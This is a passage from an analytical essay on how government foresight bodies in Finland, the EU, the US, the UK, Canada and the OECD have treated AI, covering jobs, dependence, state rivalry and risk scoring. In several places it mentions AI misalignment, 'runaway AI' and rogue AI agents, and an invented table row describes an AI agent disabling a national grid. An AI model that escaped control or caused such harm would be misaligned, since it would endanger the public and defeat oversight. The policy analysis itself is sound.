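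Linturi, who reported to the Committee on the experiment, described the Committee's job as spotting important phenomena early enough for policy to influence them (Linturi (2021), in *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä*). The session was a mixed success by that standard, because the MPs encountered the technology early but spent most of the time asking it about policy on other subjects. The Committee for the Future did address AI regulation separately, in a statement on the European Commission's proposed AI Act that it sent to the Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs.

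### Sitra's megatrends and the scenarios for 2045

Sitra, the public fund that answers to Parliament, has updated its list of megatrends several times, and several earlier editions included the state of democracy as a theme. In 2026 Sitra particularly emphasised the shrinking and ageing population, and made AI the centre of its technology trend. Mikko Dufva, a co-author, says that megatrends help people ask what is changing and what opportunities they could seize. Dufva and colleagues treat the trends as given but Finland's response as open, and they want the country to agree a new social contract, which could include the "bold and sustainable use of technology" (Sitra).

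The government's latest Report on the Future has a more defensive purpose. Officials analysed Finland's surroundings, identified the main uncertainties and built four scenarios for 2045 based on how these might interact. They then considered how to prepare for each. The work "primarily supports preparedness", according to the text submitted to parliament. This preparedness covers the country's whole situation, not just AI, but it is closer to adaptation than anything the MPs wrote in 2017.

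The MPs had asked for much of this. In their answer to the second part of Sipilä's report, they worried that the weakening of international rules might be permanent and proposed scenarios for that case. They also suggested that future reports start with the ministries' joint foresight and turn to a chosen theme only in the second part. These proposals helped shift the report toward preparation, even though the committee had warned against merely adapting to technology.

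### The case for concentrating on work

Like Singapore, Finland has far more say over how AI affects its workers than over what laboratories abroad build. It runs its own schools and benefits and sets much of its own tax and labour law, although EU rules limit some choices. If a bank replaces clerks with software, the Finnish state can decide without outside permission whether the clerks may study while drawing unemployment benefit, and it can correct the policy a few years later.

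Measures such as retraining are useful whether AI threatens a third of Finnish jobs or 7% of them, so politicians can act without first agreeing on which forecast is right.

The focus on work also helps with legitimacy, because almost every voter has some experience of work, while few can judge a claim about the safety of a neural network. For its 2017 answer, the Committee for the Future heard researchers, unions and companies, and invited school pupils to challenge MPs at the Helsinki Book Fair. Some of the pupils wanted less state involvement in working life than most of the experts did. People who have been heard may be more willing to accept changes to their benefits or training, and this kind of trust is hard to build quickly.

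However, some labour market organisations were baffled that the government had not consulted them while preparing the first part. Wide consultation also does not guarantee influence. SGI, a project that compares how countries are governed, gives Finland 9 out of 10 for foresight capacity but finds it unclear what effect the central foresight unit has on the ministries.

### Severe harms and AGI

One objection to treating AI as a question of jobs is that a government will then miss other kinds of danger. The texts from 2017 to 2019 largely support this objection. The MPs and their experts discussed harms such as unemployment, poverty in old age, inequality, discrimination by algorithms and the scoring of citizens with personal data, but they did not discuss AGI or AI causing deaths on a large scale.

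The MPs focused on work, the theme Sipilä's government had chosen, but they also asked experts to name major questions for Finland's future that nobody had discussed enough. The answers that went beyond work fell under two headings, ethics and humaneness, and did not put AGI on the agenda.

The ethics discussion comes closest to answering the objection. Researchers warned the Committee for the Future that if people do not know how and why a machine acts, the machine may end up using them. The MPs replied that someone must constantly monitor the limits of automated decisions, and they called for a regularly updated contingency plan for crises in a "technologised society". They did not say what such a crisis might be or which ministry should write the plan.

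Leaving out AGI also weakens the analysis of work. The reassuring figure of 7% depends on computers taking over only some tasks in routine jobs. Experts told the MPs that people with higher degrees faced a very small or negligible risk of extensive automation. But AGI, by definition, would match people across most cognitive tasks, including those that graduates do. New occupations, such as the "robot trainer" and "AI psychologist" on the MPs' list, would not help much if machines could do those jobs too. A foresight unit is supposed to consider futures that would overturn its main conclusion, so the MPs should have considered AGI even if they thought it unlikely in 2017.

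### More than adaptation

"Adaptation" is the wrong label for most of these documents. The Committee's answers to the four reading questions differ clearly from those in Singapore's 2016 card. Sipilä's government listed AI among forces of change, but the MPs insisted that AI's effects would depend on Finland's political choices.

They could also name who might act and by what means. By one estimate, the digital economy cost Finland about €160 million in value-added tax revenue in 2018. The Tax Administration wanted laws that would let countries exchange information and require sales platforms to disclose more. The Committee for the Future used taxation as its example to show that technology's impact is not predetermined, and accepted that Finland would need Nordic and EU partners.

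The documents are much weaker on severe harm, which may help explain why the MPs never turned their duty to steer technology into a proposal about which AI systems companies should build. They would have needed such a proposal to address a danger from the systems themselves, but not to widen access to training or make the tax system fairer. Finland could most realistically have acted on that danger through the EU.

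## The European Union: AI, dependence and values

Finland belongs to a bloc of 450 million people, and a company that could ignore a Finnish law has to take an EU law more seriously. The EU's foresight officials know this, and they have been readier than Singapore's to assume that their laws and policies can set some of the terms for AI. They have mostly asked whether Europe depends too much on systems built elsewhere, and whether those systems respect European values. They turned later to the danger that AI itself might pose, and have given it much less space.

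### Two series of reports

ESPAS, the EU institutions' joint network, publishes a report on global trends every four or five years, ahead of each new political cycle. Officials from the member institutions write it together, but it does not bind the institutions. The latest edition, *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), poses questions for the EU's incoming leaders and avoids recommending answers.

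The Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports are formal communications to Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, and in them the Commission can write what the EU "should" and "must" do. The Commission publishes them annually in principle but skipped 2024. The newest is the European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), which it calls "transitional" because it planned to use a fuller range of foresight methods from 2026. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a Norwegian tracking page, lists the 2026 report as still in preparation.

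### ESPAS from 2015 to 2024

The subtitles of the last three ESPAS reports suggest a growing sense that Europe has choices: "Can the EU meet the challenges ahead?" (2015), "Challenges and choices for Europe" (2019) and "Choosing Europe's future" (2024). These choices concern Europe as a whole, and AI became prominent among them only in the 2024 report.

ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030* (2015) covered five trends that the EU would have to take into account in its strategy: "a transformative industrial and technological revolution", an ageing but richer population, fragile globalisation, competition for resources and shifts in power. None has AI in its name, though the technological revolution comes closest. The omission is not surprising, since the report came out a year before AlphaGo's victory.

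ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030* (2019), whose lead author was the security analyst Florence Gaub, defines megatrends as developments "nearly impossible to change over the coming decade". Catalysts move faster, are less certain, and can speed up or slow down other trends. These definitions are more informative than the labels Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures used two years later, which described only how well analysts could foresee a force. ESPAS at least made clear that it thought nobody could do much about a megatrend. But its definition of a catalyst doesn't specify how much people can influence one, and AI, being fast and uncertain, fits better among the catalysts. ESPAS adds that the world of 2030 will ultimately depend on human decisions.

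Writing in 2024, Noonan and colleagues first discuss AI in a chapter on technology, one of ten on global trends. The chapter covers AI, biotechnology, new materials and clean energy in five pages. AI also comes up in their chapters on inequality, health, work and democracy. They write that political choices help to drive the acceleration of technology, along with research and economic and geopolitical ambitions, so they do not think its pace is beyond human control. But they question how much of that control governments still have. They think private companies now shape the environment in which governments operate, "rather than the other way round".

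They also name an "extreme risk" of AI "taking over" and causing "real life catastrophes", a far graver harm than any on Singapore's 2016 card or in the Finnish MPs' answers. They give it one sentence, under the heading "What we observe today", and do not explain how it might happen. They leave it out of their key uncertainties, their account of what technology could mean for the EU, and the strategic choices at the end. The strategic choice on technology is how regulation can encourage innovation and bring economic benefits while guarding against "potential harms".

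Their boldest claim about AI is that generative AI "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded", because of its effects on skills, education, the economy and the welfare state. In a later ESPAS paper, *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, the claim becomes that AI could be Europe's biggest technological disruptor since the Second World War.

The term AGI does not appear in the technology chapter or in the strategic choice on technology. Noonan and colleagues come close to the idea when they write that generative AI "towards 2040 could be a peer in human collaboration". They develop this in a short item on "digital co-workers", which cites preliminary research suggesting that people find working with a human more motivating than working with a machine. It is odd to stop at a peer, since a system that had become as good as a human colleague would presumably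 keep improving.

### The Commission's reports: a means, then also a danger

The Commission's early reports dealt with digital technology mainly as a support for other goals. The first, published during the pandemic, was about resilience, which the Commission divided into four dimensions: social and economic, geopolitical, green and digital (EU Reporter's *Commission unveils its first Strategic Foresight Report*). The second was about "open strategic autonomy", which roughly means acting independently while remaining open to trade. According to a summary by the Spanish bank Santander, *Strategic Foresight Report*, the Commission listed "digital hyperconnectivity", technological change, climate change and demography among the trends that would affect the EU's freedom to act. The 2022 report, on "twinning" the green and digital transitions, treated digital technology as a means of cutting emissions,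 and the 2023 report was about sustainability and well-being.

In 2025 the European Commission still presented AI as a means to many ends, expecting it to advance science, transform manufacturing and health care, and make better use of energy supplies. But it also called AI a "force multiplier" that gives people capabilities "once the exclusive domain of governments or experts". Its examples included advanced bioweapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous surveillance, and its source was an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic. The Commission called for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes" only after turning to the market power of a few global companies, so it is unclear whether "the extremes" refers to threats such as bioweapons or to the power of those companies.

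The recommendations are clearer. The Commission wants the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks of misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the most advanced AI models". Hannah Chia's 2017 essay in Singapore had described misalignment without using the word. Eight years later, the Commission treated it as a problem for government to address.

The examples of "controversial" technologies changed quickly. In April 2024 Noonan and colleagues included nuclear power, geoengineering, gene engineering and mining in the sea or in space. In September 2025 the Commission's examples were human augmentation, ocean exploration, solar geoengineering and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Commission wanted Europe to take a precautionary approach to all of them and to promote global bodies that could handle the risks. It did not define superintelligence, say when it might arrive or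 use the term AGI.

The 2025 report also discusses steering development more plainly than the Finnish or Singaporean documents do. The Commission writes that, to embed its values, the EU must be able to influence how companies build technology systems and "what goals they optimise for". It lists several ways to do this, including public money, research infrastructure, technical standards and institutional oversight. Its two examples are the AI Gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it considers a de facto standard for the safety of advanced AI.

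Some of these levers are in tension. The Commission proposes "regulatory simplification" for strategic projects, including the most advanced European AI models, the kind whose possible misalignment it has just asked the EU to assess. Simplification might mean no more than quicker planning permission for a data centre, and the same sentence calls for "robust institutional oversight". But a Commission that both promotes a European model and judges its safety will sometimes have to choose between those aims, and the report does not indicate which would take priority.

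### Why a large market makes these the right questions

Suppose the EU requires every developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe. A developer can then stay out of Europe, make a separate European version, or test the model it sells everywhere. Staying out means giving up a market of 450 million people and, by the Commission's count, 24 million companies. A separate version costs money to build and maintain. Testing the one model will often be cheapest, and then a rule about sales in Europe changes what engineers do in California. This influence outside Europe is called the "Brussels Effect", and Singapore has little hope of producing one. *Harnessing artificial intelligence*, a 2019 paper for the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, even called Europe a "regulatory superpower" whose standards the rest of the world would have to follow.

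The market also explains the interest in dependence, because the threat to bar a model from Europe is credible only if Europe can manage without it. The European Commission reports that three American companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure, and it fears service disruptions, espionage and economic coercion. If hospitals and tax offices ran on a single foreign system, a regulator who found it unsafe would have to either leave it running or shut those services down. People worried about misaligned AI therefore have a reason to want alternatives, even if they don't care about European industry. Carnegie Endowment (2020) had already recommended treating AI as part of strategic autonomy, although it wanted Europe to balance technological sovereignty against the benefits of global supply chains.

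Rights are worth protecting under almost any forecast of AI progress. Someone refused a loan by a faulty program needs a way to challenge the decision whether AI stalls next year or overtakes humans. More capable systems may also threaten rights in new ways. The Commission gives the example of neural data, signals from the nervous system that wearable devices might collect. Language models that already take account of emotions could use this data to judge what a person wants to hear. The Commission worries that somebody could then steer political behaviour across whole societies. Rules on who may collect the data would be useful well before anyone built such a system.

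The EU's reports also cast doubt on parts of this case. Noonan and colleagues write that the Brussels Effect "may be waning". China is increasing its presence in the bodies that set international standards, and the United States attracts investors with light regulation. They reprint a 2021 analysis by the consultancy McKinsey in which Europe led in only two of ten key technologies, new materials and clean technology. In applied AI, its average score for innovation, production and adoption was 0.4, where 1 would have put it level with the leading region. Europe also provided 14% of funding for "deep tech", companies built on new science and engineering, against more than 60% for the United States. A market that makes little of the AI it buys can still set conditions, but only as long as sellers think they are worth meeting.

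EU foresight also pays less attention to values than it appears to. *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*, by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), finds that EU-level foresight has not yet taken fundamental rights into account systematically. The agency tried to fill this gap by developing five scenarios for 2040 with 35 experts. The scenarios' two main dimensions are the EU's strength and the state of global relations, rather than technology.

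### How fast AI improves

Both series measure the speed of AI mainly by how quickly people adopt it. Noonan and colleagues illustrate acceleration with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users in two months. The Commission remarks that "rarely has a technology so rapidly achieved popular adoption". Neither series measures how quickly the systems themselves are becoming more capable. That matters more for most of the severe harms they mention, since a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, for example, would be dangerous even with a hundred users.

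The 2024 ESPAS report includes a chart of the projected effects of technological progress on jobs up to 2030, based on a 2019 Commission study. According to a note, the projections assume "no significant disruption by new technologies". Yet ten pages earlier, the report suggests that generative AI might be the biggest disruptor in the EU's history. The text acknowledges that estimates of job losses vary widely, but the chart shows only a future without that disruption.

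If capabilities grow quickly, the focus on dependence has two weaknesses. Data centres, power supplies and a skilled workforce take years to build, so by the time Europe has an independent AI industry, it could be competitive only with systems that have already been surpassed. Independence also does nothing by itself about misalignment, since a misaligned system trained in Europe is no safer than one trained elsewhere.

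RAND Europe (2025), working with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, began by asking how soon AGI might emerge, a question that the Commission's report, published three months earlier, had left out. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and drew on trends in AI capabilities and expert forecasts. It then turned to geopolitics and whether Europe was prepared. The Commission could have asked the same question, since it had already cited the Centre for Future Generations on the danger of sudden job losses from AI.

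The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU body that represents employers, unions and civil society and is a member of ESPAS, made a related complaint. In March 2026 it adopted an opinion on the Commission's report by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. The opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), describes the report as "too close to existing political trajectories". The Committee argues that megatrends extend existing developments and can therefore miss sudden breaks. It wants the Commission to write an optimistic, a pessimistic and a highly disruptive scenario, and to stress-test proposals such as technology sovereignty against them. It also wants a test of whether the EU's own administration could absorb AI into its regulatory work. But its criticism only partly supports the objection about speed, because its main worry about technology is that Europe is falling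 behind its competitors, and it does not mention the loss of control over AI.

Noonan and colleagues accept that legislation takes time to adapt, but point to two laws on online platforms and digital markets as proof that Europe "can act quickly even in complicated or fast changing areas". The Commission proposed both in December 2020, and the EU had adopted them by October 2022. That is quick for 27 countries, but it took up most of the time between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

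The Commission replies that the EU adapts well under pressure, citing the joint purchase of vaccines, the search for new gas suppliers and the post-pandemic recovery fund. This is a fairly good answer to job losses, because a government that reacts a year late can still compensate and retrain people, but a poor one to a catastrophe that leaves no time for a second attempt. For that reason, the call to consider "the extremes" was the more promising part of the 2025 report, though the Commission did not describe any. It promised alternative scenarios from 2026, but according to Europalov, its request for evidence for the 2026 report concerns the EU's long-term role in the world and "key geopolitical dimensions". AI could easily appear in those scenarios only as something that great powers compete over.

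Recent statements point in that direction. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a brochure that opens with "Delivering Europe's independence", lists AI with electric vehicles, clean technology and biotechnology among the industries in which Europe should lead. Two months later the Commission counted rogue AI agents among the shocks Europe had witnessed. In the same month an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China on AI (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)).

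## American and defence forecasters: AI and rivalry between states

The EU's foresight officials wrote about AI mainly in terms of markets and rights, and later about catching up with rivals. American intelligence analysts and British defence planners started with rivalry between states. Their job is to assess which states will be strong and what might lead them to fight, and they have described AI largely as something that could affect both. This made them quick to notice some military dangers, but doubtful that governments would agree on limits.

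### Why intelligence and defence bodies publish

The US National Intelligence Council works mostly with secret material, but it also publishes long-range studies. In the preface to *Global Trends* (2017), its then chairman, Gregory Treverton, acknowledged that this "surprises some people". He explained that the council wanted an open discussion of future risks, and that secrets "are not of much help in peering out beyond a year or two". The staff therefore visited more than 35 countries and collected ideas from over 2,500 people.

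According to World Politics Review's *How to Read the National Intelligence Council's Latest Global Trends Report*, the council's Strategic Futures Group wrote the series for incoming administrations. The group consulted its experts before anyone knew who had won the presidential election, published the report afterwards and avoided explicit recommendations.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has published its own series, *Global Strategic Trends*, since 2003. The sixth edition, released in October 2018, is for officials who plan defence policy and choose military equipment. The authors worry that without an impartial picture of the future, planners will assume one that suits the plans they already have. The team included officers from Australia, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and the ministry expected to keep some of the follow-up papers secret.

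Readers in defence have different problems from those in a civilian ministry. Finnish MPs can correct a training scheme after a few years, but a navy may have to keep a new warship for thirty. Its planners must guess what an opponent will have by then, even though the opponent hides its plans, so they pay close attention to what other states could do.

### *Global Trends* in 2017

The 2017 edition appeared eleven days before Donald Trump first took office. The council's analysts discussed AI mostly under technology, one of seven global trends.

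The forecasters contradicted themselves on jobs. They wrote in the main report that automation and AI "threaten the existence of vast swaths of current jobs", including white-collar ones. But in an annex they wrote that fears of widespread displacement had "proven unfounded", and worried that such fears might lead governments to slow the technology down. They also pointed out that governments that tax wages will collect less as machines replace workers, and that poor countries may lose low-skilled factory work, their usual route to development.

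The analysts were blunter about safety than the civilian units in Singapore, Finland and Brussels were at the time. They wrote that without regulatory standards, AI was "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", even if it was less capable than human intellect. They called existential risks from AI "real" but did not describe any, and saw an urgent need for safety standards in emerging technologies.

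The analysts expected the states with the most advanced technology to gain the power to set such standards. They thought early international talks might reduce tension, but that each state was more likely to pursue rules that benefited itself. On this view, the leading states would be able to steer AI's development, which gave a government that cared about safety a reason to stay ahead.

The analysts thought robotic and remote weapons would make wars easier to start, because attackers would risk fewer of their own people. They illustrated a related danger in "Orbits", one of their three scenarios, written as the memoirs of a fictional national security adviser. In 2028, India and Pakistan mobilise after explosions in New Delhi, and cyberattacks leave both sides unsure what is happening. AI systems advising the military misread deterrent signals as aggression. The crisis leads to the first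 use of a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. The United States and China prevent a full nuclear exchange, and arms control agreements follow.

The AI in this story makes an error when commanders have little time to check it. It does not rebel or pursue goals of its own. The scenario presents a more hopeful picture of governments than the analysts' remarks on standards do, since the great powers agree on limits, although only after a nuclear explosion.

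### *Global Trends* in 2021

The next edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (March 2021), made technology one of four "structural forces", alongside demographics, the environment and economics. The council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes such forces as "somewhat knowable or forecastable". This put AI in the same category as ageing, which does not fit the technology chapter. There the analysts called timelines uncertain and noted on a chart of AI's progress that the emergence and capability of AGI were "unclear".

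Rivalry was now much more prominent. The analysts described a race for technological dominance that was "inextricably intertwined" with the wider contest between the United States and China, and they thought those concentrating resources on technology in 2021 would probably lead in 2040. They expected AI to give strong advantages to countries that built it into their armed forces, but also to raise the risk of misuse and unintended escalation. Authoritarian governments would probably use the growing supply of personal data to monitor and even control their populations. On jobs, the analysts expected AI to transform almost every industry and recommended retraining, much as the Finns had.

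They mentioned loss of control only briefly, listing "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as existential risks. They advised planning how to mitigate such risks, as a source of "resilience to exogenous shocks". "Exogenous" is an odd word for this danger, because American companies were among the most likely to build a runaway AI, and it could easily have come from within the readers' own jurisdiction. The analysts suggested that cooperation on trustworthy AI might improve confidence between countries, but they did not repeat the 2017 warning about AI without standards.

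The five scenarios for 2040 differ mainly in how well the democracies and China do and how far states cooperate. None centres on an AI failure like the one in "Orbits". In the first, "Renaissance of Democracies", partnerships between governments and companies produce rapid technical advances while China and Russia stagnate, according to Atelier Horizons' *NIC Global Trends 2040 digest*. Technology helps determine which political system succeeds, but it is not itself the danger governments must manage.

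### *Global Strategic Trends* in 2018 and 2024

The 2018 edition of Britain's *Global Strategic Trends* sorted its main trends by the response each required. It put climate and population under "action", but information and technology under "exploitation or mitigation". This suggests it treated AI as something to use well rather than to redirect.

They made "harnessing artificial intelligence" one of 16 areas that could bring profound change. They said governments should help to build public trust in AI, and should agree a technical, legal and ethical framework for its use with allies. They warned that a government that failed to understand AI might "cede advantage to competitors". They expected automation to spread faster than the machines of the Industrial Revolution had, with a risk of violent protest by people who lost out. They also thought it could help armed forces that were short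 of recruits.

The forecasters were firm that people would remain in charge of the rules on weapons, and that "policy, not technology" would decide whether a human had to take part in a decision to use lethal force. This clearly treats the matter as a political choice, though it concerns how armies use AI, not which systems companies build. It also leaves out the pressure that rivalry puts on policy. A government that preferred to keep a human in the decision might still drop that requirement if it believed an enemy's weapons would fire first.

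The next edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) tied AI more closely to rivalry. It predicts in its summary that the desire for technological advantage will play "a central role in global power competition". Its 22 trends include growing dependence on AI and fiercer competition for a technological edge. It also warns that regulation may struggle to keep pace with AI, putting individuals and societies at growing risk.

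In their five pathways to a future world order, the regulation of technology is a sign of who holds power. In the first, common threats push states to cooperate, and a global agreement on regulating technology is one indication of this. The threats are climate change, organised crime, weapons, a pandemic and the disruption of satellites. They do not include AI, although the ministry published this edition nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT. In the third pathway, China takes the lead in setting technical standards. In the fifth, governments lose control and a network of companies takes over regulation.

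The US Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report* gives AI a similar role. In one of its scenarios, breakthroughs in gene editing and space, aided by AI and autonomous machines, "reshape global power dynamics".

### The case for planning for a contest

The best argument for this approach is that one state's restraint does not bind others. If the United States stopped work on military AI, China would still have its own reasons to continue, including economic ones. In July 2017 its government announced that it wanted China to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of the underlying technology is also civilian, so giving up advanced AI, unlike giving up nuclear weapons, might mean giving up better hospitals and factories.

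Underestimating rivalry is also more dangerous than overestimating it. A government that prepares for a contest that never comes has wasted money, but one that assumes cooperation and meets an opponent with much better cyberweapons may have no time to catch up, because armed forces take years to buy equipment and train people. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, wrote in the foreword to the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* that the risks of falling behind had never been "so severe".

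A government that cares about safety can also make this argument. If the leading states write the standards, as the American analysts expected in 2017, a government that wants strict ones needs to be among the leaders. Planning for a contest can also involve measures other than building faster, such as protecting power stations from attack or setting up direct lines between commanders so that they can correct a machine's mistake.

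However, rivals' pace may depend partly on what they think the other side is doing, so planners can't assume that rivals will build the same thing at the same speed regardless.

### Can a forecast help to cause a race?

Participants in Singapore's 2018 workshop worried that talk of an AI race would give governments a reason to cut corners. An official forecast may be more persuasive than ordinary talk. If an intelligence council predicts a race and ministers fund one, the rival could treat both the prediction and the money as proof of hostile intent. The rival would then spend more, which would seem to confirm the forecast.

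Whether a forecast of a race helps cause one depends on what each side thinks it could gain. Suppose two states must each choose between racing and holding back. Each values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a government thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is below one third. A forecast that raised *p* from a quarter to a half would therefore lead a cautious government to race, and if its rival reasoned the same way, the forecast would come true.

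Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, because the winner could dominate the loser. Racing is then the better choice whatever *p* is. The forecast does no harm, because both sides would have raced anyway.

The value of winning an AI race depends on whether the winner could control what it had built. A government that expects a hurried AI project to end in disaster has little reason to want to win. *Global Trends 2040* describes the advantages of leading in some detail but covers loss of control only with the two words "runaway AI". This imbalance is unfortunate because it would tend to make racing look more attractive than it may be.

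History offers some support to both sides. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimates suggested that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. This mistaken forecast encouraged the United States to speed up its own missile programmes before September 1961, when satellite photographs helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. But restraint can also fail. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme.

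The evidence about AI is weaker. Defence foresight does reach decision-makers. *Global Strategic Trends* was one of the main contributions to the process behind the UK's 2015 security strategy, according to a parliamentary briefing that the British authors quote. In a June 2022 policy paper, the UK Ministry of Defence called AI essential to modernising the armed forces in an era of "persistent global competition". But the paper also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which would have been reason enough to rearm without any forecast about AI. Expecting rivalry also did not stop British officials from looking into the dangers. In March 2024 the defence and foreign ministries commissioned a RAND Europe study of the strategic risks of military AI and how the UK could work with others to reduce them.

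### The end of the Strategic Futures Group

The American series stopped in 2025. On 20 August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced a reorganisation that would shrink it by more than 40% (ODNI, 2025). As part of the reorganisation, the director, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group. The group had already drafted the next *Global Trends*, according to the commentary *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, and Gabbard cancelled that too.

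In a fact sheet, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It claimed that the draft broke professional standards of analysis and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". A breach of professional standards would have been a good reason to send the draft back, but ODNI did not specify which standards were broken. Conflict with the President's priorities is a strange complaint about a series meant to re-examine the assumptions behind American policy. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation, also unrelated to AI: the draft's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

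The administration pursued technological leadership soon after dismissing its long-range forecasters, which is some evidence that such forecasts do not drive the race. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, the World Academy of Art and Science reports. The academy's *Technologies Shaping the Future* (2026) quotes the National Security Strategy of November 2025, which called for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward".

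ODNI named no successor to the group. It kept the National Intelligence Council and moved the work of several other centres into it, so the council could in principle resume long-range studies. There is no clear evidence that the council or any other American office had revived *Global Trends* by late 2026. The last known *Global Trends* assessment of AI dates from March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT's release. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) is part of an annual series that looks ten years ahead, but it comes from a private think tank. Official work continued in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* followed the 2025 defence review.

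## Risk registers and disruption surveys: AI as one danger ranked among many

Intelligence and defence analysts treat AI as part of a contest between states, while officials who plan for emergencies list it alongside floods, pandemics and power cuts. To decide which of these most needs money and attention, the officials usually ask experts to score how likely each event is and how much harm it would do.

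### Likelihood times impact

In the simplest version, analysts multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would cause. The result is the expected loss, or the average loss if the same period were replayed many times. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Event | Chance in the next two years | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack shuts a hospital's computers for a week | 50% | £20 million | £10 million |
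| An AI agent disables the national grid | 0.05% | £8 billion | £4 million |
| The same grid failure, if experts raise its chance tenfold | 0.5% | £8 billion | £40 million |

On the first estimate, the hospital attack matters more. If the experts put the chance of the grid failure at one in 200 instead of one in 2,000, the grid failure matters four times as much as the hospital attack, even though nothing about the grid or the AI has changed. Two careful people could easily differ by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened, whereas an expert on river flooding would rarely be wrong by that much, because there are decades of records to check.

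Many exercises replace the raw figures with scores from 1 to 5, which can hide the reversal. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) uses bands in which a chance above 25% scores 5 and one below 0.2% scores 1. Damage in the tens of millions of pounds scores 2, and damage in the billions scores 4. Multiplied together, these scores give the hospital attack 5 × 2 = 10 and the grid failure 1 × 4 = 4. Making the grid failure ten times as likely moves it up only one band, to 2 × 4 = 8. It still ranks second, even though its expected loss is now four times that of the hospital attack. The British government avoids this mistake by plotting likelihood and impact on a matrix instead of multiplying the scores.

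The top bands also have no upper limit. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for fatalities, so an accident that killed 1,500 would score the same on that measure as a catastrophe that killed 15 million. This matters much more for the worst harms that people fear from AI than for rail crashes.

### Canada's 35 disruptions

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, lists 35 events that could disrupt Canadian society. About 500 officials, stakeholders and foresight experts rated each event's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and estimated when it might happen.

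"People cannot tell what is true and what is not" ranked first overall. Respondents expected it in about three years, around 2027, and the unit attributed it partly to large amounts of AI-generated content. "Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure" ranked fourth and was expected in four years. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth, just behind "Billionaires run the world", and was expected in six years. The AI disruption ranked tenth for likelihood but was not in the top ten for impact, where world war ranked first and the collapse of healthcare systems third.

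Respondents were scoring something milder than the out-of-control machines the title suggests. In the unit's definition, AI advances and spreads faster than society can adapt, and few people know clearly where or how others are using it. The longer description includes biased decisions, weak privacy rules, heavy use of water and energy, AI exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and competition between companies and countries that could encourage developers to cut corners. It does not mention AGI or misalignment. The 500 well-placed respondents were not asked about the loss of control over AI, so the sixth-place ranking is little evidence of how seriously they took it.

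The unit warned that people sometimes judge high-impact events improbable because they are "too difficult to imagine or prepare for". It picked out eight disruptions that it thought were underrated in the survey, including civil war in the United States and the failure of antibiotics. It did not pick "Homemade bioweapons go viral", although this was on the list of 35 and the European Commission linked it to AI a year later.

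For seven of the disruptions, respondents also named two others that each would make more likely. The unit concluded that six of the top ten, including AI running wild, could reinforce one another in a "perfect storm". It then argued that because the six were so closely linked, each was even more probable than its score implied. That follows only if respondents ignored the links when scoring the disruptions, since otherwise the unit was counting the links twice.

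A ranking like this does not show which dangers a government can prevent. Policy Horizons Canada wrote that some disruptions can be avoided or reduced while others require adaptation, and left each department to work out which disruptions belonged in each group. The government's publications catalogue describes the series as annual but lists only the 2024 issue, so it is unclear whether the unit has repeated the survey.

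### The OECD's priorities and trajectories

The OECD compared AI's dangers with one another rather than with dangers such as floods and wars. Its Expert Group on AI Futures helped draw up a list of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, which became a survey in August 2023, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). Seventy AI specialists contributed to the resulting report, according to PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*.

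That report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), narrowed the list to ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits included faster scientific progress and higher productivity, and the risks included manipulation, disinformation, fraud and more sophisticated cyberattacks. The OECD wanted policymakers to "proactively manage" the changes AI brings.

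The next paper was about how capable AI might become. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, described four courses that they considered plausible on the evidence available in October 2025:

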